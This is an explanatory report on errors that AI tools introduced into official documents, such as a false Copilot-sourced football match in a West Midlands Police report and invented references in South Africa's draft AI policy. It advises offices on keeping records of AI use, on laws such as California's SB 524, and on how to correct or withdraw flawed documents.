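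Anyone could have found this out in a minute, but the report did not go through the people most likely to check. The policing inspectorate found that the officer planning the operation wrote the report, with approval from the most senior level of the force (Cooke, 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). It also found that some of the material never went through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part. The advisory group did not catch the errors either. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, criticises the group for not challenging claims about events on the public record.

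Both inquiries blame confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The police first planned to admit the visiting supporters, but changed their minds after talking to Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. From then on, they overstated the supporters' part in that disorder. Automation bias may have made the police more likely to accept the Copilot results, but it does not explain why the errors people made also favoured excluding the supporters.

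Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements in the report. The table shows five of them.

| Statement in the police report | What the inspectorate found | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Microsoft Copilot |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | 1,200, according to the Dutch police | The chief constable called it a "professional assumption" |
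| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Not published |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal | Not published |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention an assault on one driver | Not published |

The false match was probably the least important of these errors. It first appeared in writing eight days after the original decision, and the sentence about it mentions no disorder. The claims about Amsterdam mattered far more, because the police treated the events there as the "tipping point" for a ban.

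The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and says that a police letter of 10 October already contained some of them. AI-generated errors therefore reached the group's chair before the original decision, although the false match did not. The committee does not list all the claims that came from Copilot, so outsiders cannot tell how much Copilot contributed. The group might well have made the same decision without it. Cooke found that the first spoken briefing was not materially inaccurate and that the police also based their advice on the risk of widespread protest.

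The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the false match came from "social media scraping", not from AI. On 6 January 2026 he said it came from a Google search and the force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this, naming Copilot as the source. The committee accepted that he had not known about the use of Copilot, but others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs thought he should have asked. On 14 January the Home Secretary said she had no confidence in him, the first such declaration in two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief*. She criticised the whole operation, not just the use of AI. Guildford has since retired, and the police complaints body is investigating the conduct of the officers involved.

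### What a record has to contain

A note beside the West Ham sentence saying "Copilot search", with a name and a date, would have let Guildford answer correctly on 1 December. It would not have explained the other errors, such as the number of Dutch officers, which was 2,000 in the police letter of 10 October and 5,000 in the report two weeks later. The Dutch police say they mentioned 5,000 only as the number deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. Nobody can settle what they said, because nobody recorded the video meeting and the British officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email.

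To trace an error, an investigator has to find the earliest version that contains it and see what its author was working from. The office therefore needs to keep each version and a record of the material its author used.

| Question about the error | What the office has to keep |
|---|---|
| Did anyone use AI, and when? | The tool, its version, the user and the time |
| Did the request invite the error? | The full request, including any standard instructions |
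| Was the error already in the source? | The documents or recording supplied, or a fixed reference to them |
| Did the model introduce it? | The first draft, exactly as the tool produced it |
| Did a person introduce it later? | Each later version, with the name of whoever changed it |
| Did anyone check the statement? | The statement, the page or minute compared with it, and the result |
| Who accepted the document? | The signature and the version it applies to |

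Keeping the request to run again later is no substitute for keeping the first draft, because the model may produce different text the next time, and the supplier may have replaced the model in the meantime.

For Mrs Berg's summary, a sufficient record could look like this:

According to the record, the caseworker used version 4.2 of the meeting assistant on 12 May at 14:10, with version 3 of the standard template "Home adaptations". The source was a 38-minute recording of the meeting that day, which is kept until any appeal has ended. The first draft was saved at 14:11. The sentence "The family confirms that Mrs Berg manages the stairs" was checked against minute 21 of the recording and changed, because the daughter had said "I think" and "on good days". The caseworker signed version 2 at 15:05.

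The check is the only entry here that takes real work, and the only one that would have prevented the refusal. The first draft and version history of the case note would also let an investigator see that a colleague, not the model, had added the word "independently".

An email arranging a meeting needs none of this. The full record is worth keeping for documents in which an error could be material.

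### What the record costs and who may see it

Records of AI use take up little storage space. The transcript, request and summary of a one-hour meeting come to about 60 kilobytes as plain text. The probation service's tool has summarised 1.5 million meetings, and at that size their records would need about 90 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Audio takes more space, at about 7 megabytes for half an hour of compressed speech, but 1.5 million such recordings would still fit on one large hard disk.

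Staff time costs much more. If officers spent two minutes filling in a form for each of 1.5 million meetings, the forms would take 50,000 hours. That is a fifth of the time the ministry assumes the tool saves, at ten minutes per meeting. The software should therefore record the tool, time, request, source and drafts automatically, so that the reviewer has to record only the checks. An office also needs staff who can find a record when someone asks for it and remove other people's personal details.

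Records of AI use also create a privacy problem, because drafts can contain false and damaging statements, such as the false suicide warnings that social workers reported. Deleting such a draft destroys the evidence of how the error arose, but a colleague may copy from it if it stays in the case file. It is better to store drafts separately, mark them as unverified and restrict access to people investigating an error or answering a legal request. The GDPR does not allow an office to keep personal data longer than it needs them, so each draft should have a deletion date that falls after the appeal period ends.

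The person concerned can usually ask for a copy of personal data in the drafts, and journalists can request records under freedom of information laws. In 2025 *New Scientist* used these laws to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. Some officials will dislike knowing that a clumsy question to a chatbot could appear in a newspaper, and may use a private account instead, which leaves the office with no record. Managers can reduce this risk by telling staff in advance what the software keeps and who can read it.

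### Laws that require a record

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police agencies to have a policy on reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each such report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI helped write it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the final report. The audit trail must identify the person who used the tool and any video or audio the tool worked from. Suppliers may not sell the agency's information or use it for their own purposes.

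Axon, which sells body cameras to the police, also sells Draft One, a tool that turns the cameras' audio into a draft report. Draft One did not originally save that draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that an Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, to spare police and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". Prosecutors generally have to give the defence any material that could help it, which may include a stored draft.

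A police force could add that a draft resembles an officer's rough notes, and that a defence lawyer will use harmless differences between versions to make an honest officer look unreliable. SB 524 partly addresses this concern by not treating a draft as the officer's statement. Prosecutors do face extra work, but if a report describes a suspect reaching for a knife and the recording does not support it, only the first draft can show whether the officer or the software added the knife. An officer who overlooked the software's error has as much reason as the defence to want that draft.

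SB 524 does not require the agency to keep the request or a list of what the officer checked. In Birmingham, an officer searched with Copilot and put the result in a report. The bill might not cover a case like this, because a report that contains a fact from an AI search is not clearly a report written with AI.

Agencies do not have to publish figures on their compliance with SB 524. An auditor could compare the number of drafts the software produced in a month with the number of reports that disclose its use. If there were 1,000 drafts and 800 disclosures, the agency would have to show that officers abandoned the other 200 drafts. This comparison cannot detect the use of unapproved tools because the supplier's count does not include them.

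A narrower law that Utah passed in 2025 requires police records created with generative AI to include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have reviewed the record for accuracy. It does not require agencies to keep the first draft. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. An office should keep the logs longer if people can still challenge its decisions after six months.

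### How to correct a published document

An office that learns of an error in a published document can proceed in this order:

1. Put a warning on the document the same day, and pause any decision that relies on it and would be hard to undo.
2. Check the whole document, because the person who reported the error has probably not looked for others.
3. For each error, list the sentences that depend on it, then the findings and recommendations that depend on those sentences.
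4. Search for copies of the false statement in other documents, speeches and case files, and tell their owners.
5. Reopen every decision in which the statement could have made a difference.
6. Correct the document or withdraw it, and publish what changed and why.
7. Find the cause, and check other documents that the same team or tool produced.

The West Midlands Police case shows why the fourth step matters. An officer told the inspectorate that the force had taken its main messages for the media from the faulty report. Correcting the report alone would have left those messages in circulation.

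Moyo (2026), in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts*, describes a disciplinary hearing against three employees of the Matjhabeng municipality in South Africa. The chairperson made two rulings that appeared to rely on legal authorities that did not exist or were cited inaccurately. In July 2026 the Labour Court halted the hearing pending a review of the rulings. The municipality lost some time, but a dismissal would have been harder to reverse.

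Reopening a decision means deciding the question again without the false statement. A different official should do this, working from the original sources. Most people asked whether an error changed their decision will say that it did not, and they tend to look for new support for the old conclusion. In Birmingham, the advisory group's chair called the meeting of 24 October "a wholly fresh consideration", but the evidence came from the same police force, which had just spent a week defending its advice in public. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the police used the opportunity to harden their case, "to the extent that false claims were made".

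The new decision may be the same as the old one, or the old one may be overturned for an unrelated reason. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that a commissioner at the country's labour dispute body relied on a nonexistent judgment to allow six former Post Office employees to pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Labour Court criticised this, but declared the ruling void because the Post Office was under business rescue, a protection for companies in financial trouble that barred the claims. If the invented judgment had been the only fault, the court would still have had to work out what the law was.

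An office that reopens a decision should tell the people affected, even if the outcome stays the same. Otherwise they cannot challenge the office's view that the error was harmless.

The published correction should let a reader who used the old version see what to change. For the invented paragraph on stairlifts that cited a nonexistent article, it could read:

> Correction, 3 March. On page 12 we said that research shows stairlifts prevent falls among people over 75. The article we cited does not exist, and we have deleted the sentence. Our recommendation to fund 200 more stairlifts relied partly on it. We ask readers not to use that recommendation until we have reviewed it. An AI tool supplied the reference and we did not look it up. The earlier version remains available, marked as superseded.

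### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI for public comment on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later a civil rights group, Article One, wrote to the minister about problems with it, and the news outlet News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 sources did not exist. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he calls the failure "not a mere technical issue".

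The formal withdrawal took much longer. Cabinet approved it in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the notice appeared in the Government Gazette on 12 June and took effect that day. The draft therefore formally remained open for comment until the original deadline of 10 June, although the minister had disowned it after 16 days. Anyone who found the original notice without seeing the news could have spent May writing a response.

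The department struggled to explain where the references came from. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 May, its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, pointed to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. But when the committee's chair asked, she would not confirm that the false references came from it, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. She also said two officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it.

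A complete record would have quickly shown where each false reference came from. If one is already in the Spanish original, the officials copied it. If it first appears in the English version, it arose in translation. If it is in neither version, nor in the draft given to ChatGPT, then ChatGPT or somebody using it added the reference during editing. None of this would excuse the failure to look the references up. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its headline from Malatsi's admission of that failure.

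### What became of the officials and the redraft

The department suspended the two officials while it investigated. According to the news site TechCentral, it was the second South African department in less than a week to suspend staff over invented references in a document that Cabinet had approved. Jordan-Dyani did not name the officials and said that suspension was not a finding of guilt. In May, she expected disciplinary hearings to begin within weeks.

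MPs asked whether two people could be responsible for a document that had gone through several stages of review and approval. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He said the problem was the failure to disclose AI use, not the use of AI itself. A disclosure rule is reasonable, but it works only if people follow it, and the suspensions may make other officials more afraid to admit they used ChatGPT. Jordan-Dyani also saw limits in the rule and said the department wanted stronger verification as well as disclosure. A file listing the source and page for each claim would provide that verification.

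The minister appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the draft and its evidence, but the department is still responsible for writing the policy. Dludla (2026), in *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, reports that the panel's tasks include replacing flawed citations. That is risky if it means finding new sources for existing sentences, as the White House did with its report on children's health. The panel is also supposed to challenge the policy positions, so it can recommend removing unsupported claims.

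The timetable for the new draft has slipped. In May the department planned to take it to Cabinet in November and December and publish it for comment in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by late October the draft was due to reach Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. The public will therefore comment about a year later than it first did. *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that in November the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. The department is trying to restore trust in the policy, so it should at least be able to tell Parliament how the work is going.

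The false references caused only part of this delay. Malatsi admitted at the hearing that the government lacked the expertise to lead on AI policy, and the department is using the extra time to rework the content and learn from the panel. It could have corrected the reference list much sooner.

### Withdrawal or quiet replacement

There was a case for withdrawing the draft even though, as Dludla reports, the government defended it as only a starting point for public comment and said that much of its content had faced no significant challenge. Neither readers nor the department could tell which parts rested on real evidence. Withdrawal also did little harm, because the draft was not yet in force and no one's benefits or permits depended on it. Withdrawing a manual that caseworkers use every day could do more harm.

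When invented references turned up in its white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection, South Africa's Department of Home Affairs withdrew only the reference list and kept the paper, on the grounds that the text did not cite any of the listed works, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1548*. If so, removing the list does not change the paper's arguments, but it does not supply evidence for them either, and a reader may fairly ask why officials added a list of works they had not used. To address the cause, the department also suspended two senior officials and commissioned an independent review of its policy documents going back to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

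In a quiet replacement, the office puts a new file at the old address and says little or nothing about the changes. This is appealing because it is quick and keeps the document available. But anyone who downloaded or quoted the earlier version has no way of knowing that it was wrong, and anyone who compares the two will suspect that the office hoped the changes would go unnoticed. The White House handled its health report this way, and Deloitte's corrected report for the Australian government did not name the tools that had caused the errors. ENISA issued a revised version of its report that corrected some of the links, according to Tech Policy Press, but readers need to know which ones.

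| Response | When it is suitable | What readers need |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the file without a notice | Spelling, layout and other changes that do not affect meaning | Nothing |
| Correct the file and publish a notice | The office has checked the whole document and knows which claims are affected | The old and new wording, the reason, and the effect on findings |
| Withdraw the document | The main findings depend on the errors, or the office cannot tell how far they extend | A notice at the original address, the reason, and what to use in the meantime |

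An office that does not yet know how far the errors extend can suspend the document, check it in full, and then decide whether to correct or withdraw it. If the document is a manual in daily use, staff need interim instructions before it goes offline, even if these only tell them to consult the law directly.
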